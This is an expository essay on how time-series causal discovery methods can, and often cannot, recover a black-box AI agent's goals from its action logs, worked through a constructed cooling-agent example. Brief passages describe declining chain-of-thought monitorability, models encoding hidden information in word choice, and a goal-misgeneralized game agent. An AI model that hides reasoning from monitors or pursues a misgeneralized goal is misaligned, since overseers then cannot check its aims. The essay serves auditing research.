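# How far time-series causal discovery can recover what a black-box agent is pursuing

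## What an action log contains and what an auditor wants to learn from it

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which variables in a system affect which others. In time series, where the same quantities are measured repeatedly, the order of events helps because a cause does not come after its effect. The economist Clive Granger gave the field its first widely used test in the 1960s. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski et al., 2026) describes later uses in neuroscience, Earth science and healthcare.

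An AI agent's action log is a time series that records what the agent observed, what it did and what followed. An auditor may want to learn from this log what the agent is trying to bring about. Often the auditor can see only the agent's inputs and outputs, which makes it a black-box agent. People can read such logs and form an impression, for instance that an agent is cautious when uncertain, but *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI, describes this as slow, subjective and hard to scale, and calls for automated methods.

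Causal discovery is one candidate method. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions, and the method looks for one that gives the agent's behaviour a high total score. Both methods are limited to what the log contains.

### The loop and the part of it that reaches a log

An agent and its world affect each other in a loop. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write one turn of it as four steps:

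w(t) ~ P( w(t) | w(t−1), a(t−1) )
o(t) ~ P( o(t) | w(t) )
m(t) ~ P( m(t) | m(t−1), o(t) )
a(t) ~ P( a(t) | m(t) )

The state of the world, w, depends on its previous state and the agent's last action. That state produces an observation, o, which may show only part of it. The agent updates its memory, m, then chooses an action, a, based on the updated memory. The top line is the environment dynamics, the rule for how the world changes. The bottom two lines make up the policy, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does.

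Only o and a cross the boundary between agent and world, so a log can easily capture them. Memory stays inside the agent, and the log includes the world state only as far as somebody measures it. Reward appears in none of the four lines because a training program computes it to shape the policy, and a finished agent can run without it.

For agents built on large language models, observations are mostly prompts and tool results, and actions are messages and tool calls. How much of this an auditor can see depends on who runs the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and carries out its requests. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built a research harness that records nearly everything outside the model: the system prompt, the full context before each model call, every tool call, every file change, and which stored memories went into the context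 and in what form. Hagar notes that commercial products often don't expose their memory systems in this way.

Hagar asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in over 3,000 trials, with the search results held fixed. A stored memory that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. An auditor whose log lacked that memory would see the same question and search results followed by different citations, and could not explain the difference from the log.

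Everyday logs can be much less detailed than Hagar's. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that records a database call but leaves out both the query and the data returned. They also describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a human's approval, while the log shows only the email that was sent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which user request authorised the recipient. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, along with inputs, tool calls and outcomes.

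Nian and colleagues point out that even a full trace records what each step did and not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies causally. They also prove that if the record never includes a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent kept the rule, however many events it contains. This small result about compliance carries over to goals.

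An auditor often cannot simply read the agent's reasoning. The trace format in *AgentAudit* (2026), an evaluation framework, includes reasoning only "when available". According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), OpenAI began to show users only summaries of the reasoning with its o1 model, and Anthropic and Google followed with redacted or rewritten reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a test on 22 human-rights cases, OpenAI's models used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 hidden reasoning tokens per case, but the summary was empty in 50, 20 and 7 per cent of cases under three set-ups.

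Even with access to an agent's written reasoning, an auditor could not be sure what the agent is pursuing, because the reasoning may not match the underlying computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists several ways this can happen. For example, a model may settle on an answer and write the justification afterwards, or encode information in its choice of words that a reader cannot see. The paper also reports that monitorability is declining. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. An auditor who has reasoning text should use it, but a method that needs it will fail on many of the agents that most need checking. The case to study is therefore a log that contains only observations, actions and outcomes.

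### A constructed example: the cooling agent

The following example is constructed. It describes no real system, and its numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy.

An agent cools a room of computers. At each time step t the computers give off a heat load D(t), the agent sends a cooling command A(t), and a sensor reads the temperature T(t), measured from the desired level, so that T = 0 means exactly right. Three equations describe the whole system:

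D(t) = 0.9 D(t−1) + e(t)
T(t) = D(t) − A(t−1)
A(t) = 0.9 k D(t)

At each step, the load is nine tenths of its previous value plus unpredictable noise, e(t). Cooling takes one step to arrive, so the temperature depends on the previous command. The agent therefore has to act on a forecast, and the natural forecast of the next load is 0.9 D(t). The number k sets how strongly the agent acts on the forecast. It acts at full strength when k = 1 and does nothing when k = 0.

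This is a control system, and *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) gives the standard names for its parts. The heat load is the disturbance, an outside influence on the controlled quantity. The command is the controller's output. The desired level is the reference, and Kennaway remarks that in a living organism it lies somewhere inside and may be hard to find. The cooling agent departs from Kennaway's diagram because it reads the load and acts before the temperature has moved, whereas a thermostat reads the temperature it controls.

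Now suppose the room holds two racks of computers. Both receive the same load and the same cooling, so their temperatures, T1 and T2, are equal at every step. One agent might keep T1 at the desired level and be indifferent to T2. Another might keep the average of T1 and T2 at that level. An agent's target variable is the feature it acts to bring to or keep at some value, so these two agents have different target variables. Yet they send the same commands and leave identical logs, however long the auditor watches.

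*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. A log from training would fit an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that heads right equally well. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Training had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, so knowing the reward would have pointed an auditor to the wrong goal.

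### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. For the cooling agent, the arrows run from D(t−1) to D(t), from D(t) to A(t), and from both D(t) and A(t−1) to the temperature of each rack at time t. If each variable has a separate node for each time step, the graph has no cycles, even when the agent and the world affect each other, because an action can change only later observations.

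A structural causal model also gives an equation for each variable, representing the mechanism that sets its value. The three cooling equations form such a model. The model also covers what happens under an intervention. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines an intervention as replacing a variable's usual mechanism "by a chosen value or distribution" while leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. Setting cooling to 5 by hand, for example, is usually written do(A = 5).

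Observing a value is different from setting it. If the log shows strong cooling at some moment, the load was high then, because the load drives the cooling command. But an engineer who sets the cooling high doesn't change the load at that moment. Butler and colleagues warn that, depending on the method, an arrow from X to Y can mean either that the past of X helps to forecast Y (the predictive sense, which Granger's test checks) or that setting X would change the distribution of Y (the structural sense). An auditor who asks what an agent's actions do wants the structural sense, but a log by itself contains only observed values.

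Two variables can vary together without one directly affecting the other. One reason is a confounder, a variable that affects both and is often missing from the record. For example, heat load affects both the cooling command and the temperature, so they rise and fall together within the same step, even though a command takes a step to reach the racks. An analyst can account for heat load if the log includes it; otherwise the pattern looks like a direct link.

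Déletang and colleagues built a small maze to show the same thing for goals. The agent had to find a reward pill in the left or right arm, and the floor type, grass or sand, always corresponded to the pill's side. Two agents, trained differently, both went to the correct side with a probability of at least 0.98. Their ordinary runs did not show whether they were following the pill or the floor, because a common cause had set both.

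Inferring a causal graph from recorded data requires assumptions. A common one is that the record includes every confounder. Another is faithfulness, which holds that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent. Kennaway phrases it as "no causation without correlation" and argues that control systems routinely violate it, which is a problem for studying agents that keep variables under control.

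### Four questions, and how much a graph answers

An auditor can put four questions to a log, each harder than the one before.

1. What does the agent respond to?
2. What do its actions affect?
3. Which of those effects does it act for the sake of?
4. What would it do elsewhere?

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a policy as responding to a variable X if some intervention on X would, in some circumstances, change the decision. In a correct causal graph, only variables with a directed path to the action can meet this definition. The cooling agent responds to the load but not to the temperature. Under the equations above, warming a rack by hand would not change the agent's command. An auditor who searched only among the variables the agent responds to would therefore miss its target.

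We can see what the actions affect just as easily by following the arrows out of A, which lead to both racks' temperatures but not to the load. A correct graph therefore answers the first two questions directly, but getting one is a separate problem.

A graph of causes and effects doesn't show which effects an agent intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and in doing so destroys Alice's car. Bob foresaw both outcomes, and the graph would have the same kind of arrow from the fire to each. Under the paper's test, Bob intended to get the money because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed.

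To mark the difference, both groups add a node for utility, the score that the agent's decisions are meant to raise. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that outcome to utility. Everitt and colleagues find the same condition for what they call an instrumental control incentive, where controlling a variable is a means to a higher score. The utility node is the added assumption, because utility is not a column in the log and somebody has to supply the node and decide which arrows enter it. For the cooling agent, one version of the graph has an arrow into utility from T1 alone, and another has arrows from both T1 and T2. The two versions are otherwise identical and fit the data equally well.

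The graph still helps here because it rules out some possible goals. No path leads from the cooling command to the heat load, so the agent cannot be cooling in order to change the load, unless it is mistaken about what its commands do. That exception matters because intention, according to Ward and colleagues, depends on the agent's own picture of the world. Beliefs and goals are hard to separate in any case. *Math for AI safety* shows that someone who already knows an agent's utility can work out its beliefs from the point at which it switches between two medical treatments, but the auditor of a log starts out knowing neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs.

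The problem remains even if the goal is drawn as a cause of the behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) draws preferences and beliefs as leading to a goal, and the goal as leading to a route on a map. The researchers trained their system with the true goals from a simulator, and do not claim that the hidden nodes could be identified without them.

How the agent would act in new conditions depends on its goal, but also on what it can observe, whether it adapts, and how it models the world. Suppose the load on rack 2 doubles while rack 1's load stays the same. An agent that holds rack 1's temperature steady has no reason to change its commands. One that holds the average temperature steady should cool harder, if it can see both loads and adapts to the change. The existing log is consistent with both predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*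 (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the problem remains even for an observer who sees the agent's decisions, their context and the resulting utility. For a competent agent that acts optimally according to its own model of the world, these data only partly determine how it will behave in new conditions, because different internal models can fit the same data but favour different actions when conditions change.

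## How time-series causal discovery turns a log into a causal graph

A causal-discovery algorithm takes a table with one column per variable and one row per time step, and returns a graph with arrows between the columns. Different methods use different evidence for an arrow. Granger's test checks whether one column helps predict another. PCMCI and LPCMCI look for pairs of columns that become independent once the test accounts for other columns, while VARLiNGAM and DYNOTEARS fit a system of equations.

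### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, first defined a series X as causing a series Y if we can predict Y better from all the information in the universe than from all of it except X. Nobody has that much data, so Granger limited the definition to a chosen set of recorded series and to linear predictions, and measured accuracy by the variance of the prediction error. Whether the graph has an arrow from X to Y therefore depends on which series the analyst included.

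In practice the analyst picks a window of Q past steps and fits two autoregressions, which are equations that predict a series from past values. Butler and colleagues give them in this form:

Model 1: Y(t) = α1 Y(t−1) + … + αQ Y(t−Q) + ε(t)
Model 2: Y(t) = α1 Y(t−1) + … + αQ Y(t−Q) + β1 X(t−1) + … + βQ X(t−Q) + ε(t)

Model 2 can never fit worse, because setting every β to zero turns it into Model 1. An F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. If RSS1 and RSS2 are the two models' sums of squared errors and n is the number of rows, then

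F = [ (RSS1 − RSS2) / Q ] / [ RSS2 / (n − 2Q) ]

Suppose n = 200, Q = 2, and adding X cuts the squared error from 120 to 100. Then F is about 19.6. By chance alone, F would exceed about 3 only one time in twenty, so the analyst draws an arrow from X to Y.

The conditional version adds the past of every other recorded series to both models, so X gets an arrow to Y only if its past contains information about Y that the other series lack. This removes arrows that appear because a third recorded variable drives both X and Y, or because X affects Y only through that variable.

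Transfer entropy applies the same idea to uncertainty instead of error variance:

TE(X→Y) = H( Y(t+1) | past of Y ) − H( Y(t+1) | past of Y and past of X )

The entropy, H, is high when the next value is hard to guess and zero when it is certain. Transfer entropy works for symbols, such as tool names, as well as for numbers, and it does not require a linear relationship. Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, point out that it is equivalent to Granger causality when the variables follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, note that transfer entropy needs long event sequences to give reliable estimates.

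### PCMCI and LPCMCI

Conditioning on more series makes the arrows a test finds more credible, since fewer outside explanations remain, but it also makes real arrows harder to detect. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this loss of detection with a known climate link: tropical Pacific temperatures affect air temperatures in British Columbia about two months later. The researchers added seven artificial series that had no effect on British Columbia to 468 months of data. A test that conditioned on the whole past of every series detected the link in only 40 per cent of runs.

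The PCMCI method conditions on fewer variables. Its first stage selects likely causes for each variable. It starts with every past value of every series, up to a maximum lag, and drops those that show no association with the variable. It then drops candidates that become independent of the variable once the test accounts for the strongest remaining candidate, then the two strongest, and so on.

The second stage tests each possible arrow from X to Y at lag τ. PCMCI leaves the arrow out if

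X(t−τ) is independent of Y(t), given the shortlisted causes of Y(t) and the shortlisted causes of X(t−τ)

Conditioning on the causes of Y accounts for rival explanations, and conditioning on the causes of X accounts for X's own history. That history matters because slow-moving series resemble their own past and can easily look related to each other even when they are not. In the climate example, PCMCI detected the link in more than 80 per cent of runs.

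PCMCI draws arrows only from the past to the present. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) introduced an extension, PCMCI+, that also draws arrows within a time step, for data too coarse to show the delay between cause and effect. Both assume that the record includes every common cause.

*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) introduces LPCMCI, which drops the assumption that every common cause is measured. In the graph it returns, a two-headed arrow joins two variables that share a hidden cause, and a circle at the end of an edge means that the data don't determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail.

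Past values make it possible to detect a cause that nobody recorded. Suppose X and Y vary together within a time step. If X affected Y, the previous value of X would normally be related to Y too, through the current value of X. If the test finds no such relation, X probably doesn't cause Y. If the test also finds no relation between the previous value of Y and the current value of X, the remaining explanation is a hidden common cause.

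LPCMCI alternates between removing edges and working out the direction of those that remain, and uses the causes it has already identified to improve later tests. Gerhardus and Runge prove that it returns the right graph if faithfulness holds and every independence test gives the correct answer. That graph may still contain many circles. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) notes that LPCMCI often cannot single out one causal structure even with unlimited data.

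Gerhardus and Runge tested LPCMCI with five settings on three years of daily flow data from three Bavarian rivers. The Iller joins the Danube upstream of the Danube gauge, and LPCMCI drew an arrow from the Iller to the Danube with four of the settings. With all five, it drew a two-headed arrow between the Iller and the Isar, which is plausible because the same weather affects both. But with two settings it drew an arrow from the Isar to the Danube, although the Isar joins the Danube downstream of the gauge.

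### VARLiNGAM and DYNOTEARS

When one variable affects another within a single time step, independence tests often cannot distinguish cause from effect. *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity* (Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) introduced VARLiNGAM, which uses the non-Gaussian shape of the noise to identify which variable is the cause.

Two coin flips show the principle. Heads scores +1 and tails −1. Let X be the first coin's score and Y the sum of both scores, so Y is X plus noise. If we predict Y from X, the error is the second coin's score, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best straight line is X = Y/2. The error is then 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. Its size depends on Y, which shows that this direction is wrong. If both scores were Gaussian instead, the error would be independent of the predictor in both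 directions, and we couldn't tell from the data which direction was right.

VARLiNGAM applies this idea to the model

x(t) = B0 x(t) + B1 x(t−1) + … + Bk x(t−k) + e(t)

where x(t) lists all the variables at time t, B0 holds the effects within a time step, and the other matrices hold the lagged effects. The method first fits an ordinary autoregression with lag matrices M1 to Mk and computes its errors. It then searches those errors for the matrix B0 that leaves independent noise. Finally, it corrects the lagged effects with the formula Bτ = (I − B0) Mτ, where I is the identity matrix.

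The correction can change the graph. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe three series that each carry over nine tenths of their previous value. Within each step, the first affects the second and the second affects the third. An ordinary autoregression shows a lagged arrow from the first series to the third, although there is no direct effect between them at any lag. But they expect their method "to fail completely" if the noise is Gaussian or close to it.

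DYNOTEARS treats the search for a graph as an optimisation problem. Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, look for the weights that minimise

(1/2n) ‖X − XW − YA‖² + λW ‖W‖₁ + λA ‖A‖₁, subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

X is the table of current values, Y the table of past values, and d the number of variables. W and A hold the strengths of the same-step and lagged arrows. The first term is the prediction error, and the next two penalise arrows so that weak ones drop out. The constraint adds up the squared weights around every closed loop of same-step arrows and equals zero only if there are no loops. Because the expression is smooth, a standard optimiser can handle it without trying graphs one by one.

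Pamfil and colleagues applied DYNOTEARS to the daily returns of 97 stocks, two of which were different share classes of Alphabet. The direction of the arrow between these two depended on whether the model included past values. An auditor should therefore be careful about the direction of an arrow between near-duplicate columns in a log. Butler and colleagues also warn that DYNOTEARS gives different results when the data are rescaled, so switching a temperature column from Celsius to Fahrenheit could change the graph.

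### What each method assumes

The table compares the methods on four assumptions. One is a stable causal structure, which means that the same mechanisms operate at every step. An agent that learns during a run, or moves from planning to execution, may violate this assumption.

| Method | No hidden confounders | Faithfulness | Stable causal structure | Fast enough sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granger test and transfer entropy | Yes | Only for reading a missing arrow as "no effect" | Yes | Yes; the standard versions leave out same-step effects |
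| PCMCI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; lagged arrows only |
| LPCMCI | No | Yes | Yes | Partly; same-step arrows allowed |
| VARLiNGAM | Yes | No, but needs linear equations and non-Gaussian noise | Yes | Partly; same-step arrows allowed if they form no loops |
| DYNOTEARS | Yes | No, but needs linear equations and either non-Gaussian or equal-variance noise | Yes, and the same in all pooled runs | Yes, although it allows same-step arrows |

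An auditor can check some of these assumptions, such as linearity, at least roughly. Butler and colleagues describe the absence of hidden confounders as "entirely untestable", so the auditor can only judge that assumption from what they know about the agent's surroundings.

### Preparing a log of tool calls

These methods need rows of data at regular time intervals, but an agent's log is usually a list of events at irregular times. If the agent were a hypothetical coding agent that searches files, edits them, runs tests and sends messages, the auditor would have to make several choices before running any algorithm on its log.

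The auditor has to choose the variables. The tool's name could go in one column, or each tool could have its own yes/no column. If every row contains exactly one call, the yes/no columns always add up to one, so each is an exact function of the others. This causes problems for both regressions and independence tests. The log also needs columns for outcomes, such as the number of failing tests.

The type of data limits the choice of method. PCMCI can handle discrete columns with a suitable independence test, and Pamfil and colleagues suggest a logistic version of DYNOTEARS for yes/no data. VARLiNGAM is built for continuous variables. Gerhardus and Runge found that extra rounds of refinement improved LPCMCI's results on continuous series but made them worse on discrete ones.

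The time step is harder to choose. With one row per call, a lag of one might mean a second or an hour, and the effect of a ten-minute software build would appear at a different lag each time. With one row per minute, a lag always represents the same amount of time, but many rows are empty and several calls can fall into the same row, which hides their order.

The auditor must also decide how many lags to include. Butler and colleagues note that a short window misses slow effects, while a long one adds irrelevant columns that obscure real effects. A short window can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the cooling agent works at half strength (k = 0.5) and adds a small random variation, u(t), to each command:

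A(t) = 0.45 D(t) + u(t)

Suppose the variance of u is a tenth of the variance of the noise in the load, and the log omits the load. A regression of temperature on one lag of temperature and one lag of the command gives the command a coefficient of about +0.2, which wrongly implies that cooling heats the room. The sign is wrong because strong commands coincide with heavy loads, and heavy loads persist. With two lags of each variable, the coefficient is −1, which is correct, because the missing load can be calculated from D(t−1) = T(t−1) + A(t−2).

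Many episodes are too short to analyse alone, so the auditor may need to pool them. If 200 episodes have 30 rows each and the model uses three lags, each episode loses its first three rows, leaving 5,400 rows in total. Pooling the rows in DYNOTEARS assumes that every episode has the same causal structure, which is doubtful if users gave the agent different tasks.

*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (Minorics, Turkmen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more flexible approach, which runs a Granger test on each series separately and then combines the p-values, for example by doubling their median. The strength of an effect can vary between episodes, but the method assumes that the effect is present in all of them or in none. It also tolerates some dependence between episodes, whereas the most widely used test of this kind assumes there is no dependence.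 Neither method is safe if actions in one episode affect outcomes in another, which could happen when several agents edit the same code.

One short run may not contain enough data for any of these methods. For this case, Prasad and colleagues use a language model to estimate how probable two event sequences are under each causal direction. But their method assumes that one sequence causes the other and only determines the direction, so it cannot show whether an agent's actions had any effect.

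### How false arrows appear and true ones disappear

A hidden driver can create an arrow if it reaches one variable before another. Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, studies a simple case. With no effect of y on x, the equations are:

x(t) = a x(t−1) + η ξ(t−1) + ω(t)
y(t) = b y(t−1) + ξ(t)

The outside input, ξ, reaches y immediately and x one step later. An analyst can infer ξ(t−1) from the past of y, and this helps predict x, so a Granger test draws a false arrow from y to x. Similarly, if customer requests reached an agent immediately and a server a minute later, the agent's tool calls could seem to cause the server's load. Arai's modified test removes the false arrow, but it assumes that x does not affect y and that the hidden input ξ has no memory.

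Slow sampling can create and hide arrows. Granger noted that if an effect takes one time unit and the data cover only every second unit, cause and effect can seem simultaneous. A one-way effect can also look like feedback.

Barnett and Seth (2016) found in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* that Granger causality shrinks exponentially as the sampling interval grows beyond the causal delay, so slow sampling can hide real effects. Granger causality nearly vanishes at some intervals, but at others a slower rate improves detection. Recording as fast as possible is therefore not always best for the analysis, although an auditor can always thin out a detailed log later.

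Recording only some time steps can hide an effect completely. Suppose the log for the half-strength cooling agent includes load, command and temperature, but only for every second step. The temperature at time t depends on the command at t−1, which is missing. The command at t−2 is in the log, but it adds nothing to a forecast that already uses the load at t−2. The resulting graph therefore has no arrow from command to temperature, even though every command cools the room.

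Systems without randomness cause a different problem. Butler and colleagues give the example of two coupled logistic maps, in which X affects Y but Y does not affect X:

X(t) = 3.9 X(t−1) (1 − X(t−1))
Y(t) = 3.7 Y(t−1) (1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2 X(t−1))

Rearranging the second equation gives X in terms of two successive values of Y:

X(t−1) = 5 ( 1 − Y(t−1) − Y(t) / (3.7 Y(t−1)) )

If Y moves from 0.5 to 0.777, for instance, X(t−1) must have been 0.4, and the first equation then gives X(t) = 0.936. The past of Y, the effect, therefore predicts X, the cause. Butler and colleagues conclude that a Granger test would find that Y "Granger-causes" X, the reverse of the true causal direction.

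Under a strict reading of Granger's definition, this arrow would not appear, because X's own past already predicts X perfectly and Y's past cannot improve the prediction. It can appear in practice if the measurements of X are noisy or the fitted model is too simple. The strict definition also misses the true arrow from X to Y, because Y's past reveals X and so predicts Y perfectly without it. Granger's paper excludes such cases by limiting the theory to series with some randomness.

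Another method, convergent cross mapping, uses this reversal. It counts X as a driver of Y if X can be reconstructed from the history of Y. Butler and colleagues caution that the method is sensitive to noise, and that a strong one-way effect can look like an effect in both directions.

When an agent follows an exact rule, a test can miss arrows even if the agent's surroundings are noisy. In the original cooling equations, the command is always a fixed multiple of the load, so a forecast that uses the history of one gains nothing from the history of the other. A conditional Granger test on load, command and temperature therefore finds no arrows, although the load affects the command and both affect the temperature. If the agent adds random variation to its commands, the test finds the arrow from command to temperature, with the correct coefficient of −1. Agents built on language models often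 choose their outputs partly at random, which may help an auditor in the same way.

### Prediction or mechanism

The missing arrow from command to temperature illustrates a wider dispute about Granger causality. Hu and colleagues argued in 2011 that the measure does not capture how strongly one series influences another, because its size does not consistently track the coefficients in the equations that generated the data. In one of their examples, the past of one variable fully determines a second variable, and the second variable has zero Granger causality despite its non-zero coefficient.

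Barrett and Barnett reply that Granger causality was meant to measure how much a series reduces prediction error, which a redundant series does not do, and not to measure mechanism. They also point out that changing a variable's units changes its coefficient but not its Granger causality, so one number cannot measure both mechanism and reduction in prediction error.

This is a good defence of the measure, but if an engineer increased the cooling by hand, the temperature would fall whatever the result of the Granger test. To predict that effect from a log, the auditor needs a structural model and has to accept its additional assumptions.

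### What an arrow at an action means for a goal

Even in a correct graph, the arrow from the load to the command does not show whether the agent protects the temperature of rack 1 or the average of both racks. It also does not show that the agent protects a temperature at all, since a program that copies a load forecast into the command would produce the same arrow.

Arrows from the command can lead to side effects as well as to the target, and we can't distinguish them by strength alone. Suppose the log also records electricity use, which rises with every command. The arrow to electricity use is as real as the arrow to temperature, and may be easier to detect, because an agent that keeps the temperature steady leaves little temperature variation to explain. Runge and colleagues suggest ranking arrows by strength when exploring a large dataset. Here, that ranking could put electricity use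 above the temperature the agent is trying to control.

A missing arrow can rule out a goal, as it did for the heat load, but only if the auditor can trust it. Runge and colleagues consider a missing arrow more robust than a detected one because it depends on weaker assumptions, but these include faithfulness, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps a variable under control. An arrow can also be missing because the graph's window is too short. If an agent sends a client weekly reports to win a contract renewal six months later, a graph with a four-week window cannot show an arrow from the reports to the renewal. An auditor who trusted the missing arrow would rule out the agent's actual goal.

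## Why successful goal pursuit hides its own causal links

Causal discovery needs variables that vary. An agent that keeps a temperature steady removes most of the variation in that temperature, and with it most of the evidence in the log that the agent affects it. This evidence decreases as the agent gets better at its job.

### A controller that seems unrelated to its target

Kennaway simulated a very simple feedback controller:

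dO/dt = k (R − P)
P = O + D

P is the controlled variable, R the reference, O the controller's output and D the disturbance. The output rises while P is below R and falls while P is above it. The controller has no access to the disturbance.

Kennaway held R at 0 and set k to 100, which lets the controller correct an error in about a hundredth of a second. The disturbance drifted at random over about a second, with a standard deviation of 1. A run of a million steps, each a thousandth of a second long, gave these correlations:

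| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

The controller worked well, since P varied 23.2 times less than the disturbance. But variables that are directly linked have correlations close to zero, while some with no direct link are almost perfectly correlated.

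All three values follow from how well the controller works. With R at 0, the output's rate of change is −kP, so P is proportional to that rate of change. A quantity that stays within bounds has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change. To see why, take any quantity x over a stretch of time from a to b. The average of x times its rate of change is

[ x(b)² − x(a)² ] / 2(b − a)

The numerator of this fraction stays bounded while the denominator grows, so the average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. O and P are therefore uncorrelated. Since D = P − O, the covariance of P and D equals the variance of P, so their correlation is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The same algebra gives −0.999 for O and D.

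A longer run does not help, because it only measures these values more precisely. Kennaway treats 0.043 as indistinguishable from zero, since unrelated series of this kind can easily reach 0.05 by chance in a run of this length. The algebra suggests that the true value is not zero, but it gets smaller as control improves. Faster sampling adds little, because the disturbance barely changes from one sample to the next. Slower sampling can be worse, as Kennaway shows with a randomly varying voltage and the current it drives through a capacitor. The voltage fully determines the current, but if the samples are too far apart, no statistical measure detects the connection.

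Recording the disturbance can restore the link, because P is exactly O + D, but the record has to be almost complete. Kennaway split the disturbance into a measured part, with 90 per cent of the variance, and an unmeasured part. The correlation between P and the sum of the output and the measured part was only 0.132. This was because the unmeasured part, though small compared with the whole disturbance, varied about seven times as much as P did.

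These correlations compare values at the same moment. A Granger test looks at the past, and in one direction it can do better. Over a short step δ, the output changes by −kδP(t), so fast and accurate readings of P help to forecast the output, and the test can show that the controller responds to P. The effect of the output on P stays hidden. The two equations together give

P(t+δ) = (1 − kδ) P(t) + D(t+δ) − D(t)

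Only the change in the disturbance is new at each step, and past values of P already show all the earlier changes. Past outputs therefore add almost nothing to a forecast of P.

A goal that changes is easier to find. When Kennaway let the goal R vary too, the controlled variable P followed it with a correlation of 0.998. If a user occasionally enters a new temperature setting and the log includes it, an auditor can look for the variable that follows the setting. If the goal is fixed inside the agent, the log has no such changes to match. Kennaway's alternative is to disturb the suspected target and check whether it stays steady, which requires an experiment.

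### The cooling agent at different strengths

The cooling agent hides its effect in another way, because it acts on a forecast of the load. Combining its three equations gives

T(t) = 0.9 (1 − k) D(t−1) + e(t)

At full strength (k = 1), the temperature is e(t), the noise that arrives after the agent has acted. Nothing earlier in the log helps to predict this noise, so past cooling does not Granger-cause temperature, even though the variance of the temperature would be 5.3 times as large without the agent.

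At half strength, k = 0.5, the temperature is 0.45 D(t−1) + e(t). The previous command, A(t−1), is also 0.45 D(t−1), so

T(t) = A(t−1) + e(t)

A regression of temperature on the previous command therefore gives a coefficient of +1, although each unit of cooling lowers the temperature by one unit. As in the earlier short-window example, the sign is wrong because strong commands coincide with heavy loads, and at half strength the agent leaves half of the predictable heat in the room. With a longer window, the apparent effect fades because the load can be inferred from the temperature's own history.

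For any other strength, the coefficient is (1 − k)/k. In the table, e has variance 1, so the temperature has variance 5.3 with no cooling.

| Strength, k | Regression coefficient | True effect | Variance of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | −1 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | −0.6 | −1 | 10.6 |

The agents with k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 control the temperature equally well, but their coefficients have opposite signs. The agent with k = 2.5 makes the temperature less steady than it would be with no agent, and its coefficient is the closest to the true value.

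Random variation in the agent's actions brings the effect back, and the equations show how strongly. Suppose a full-strength agent adds a random amount, u(t), to each command, with a tenth of the variance of e:

A(t) = 0.9 D(t) + u(t)
T(t) = e(t) − u(t−1)

A forecast of the temperature from past loads and temperatures now has an error variance of 1.1. Adding the commands to the forecast makes it possible to compute u(t−1) as A(t−1) − 0.9 D(t−1), which lowers the error variance to 1. Analysts usually measure the strength of a Granger link as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, here ln(1.1), or about 0.095.

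This number measures how random the agent is, relative to the noise in the load. If u had the same variance as e, the strength would be ln(2), about 0.69, and the temperature would be less steady. If u had a hundredth of e's variance, the strength would be about 0.01. The importance of the goal does not enter the calculation, so two agents that send the same commands get the same score, even if an overheated room would be a disaster for one and the other only slightly prefers a steady temperature. A more important goal might give an agent a reason to be less random, which would weaken the signal.

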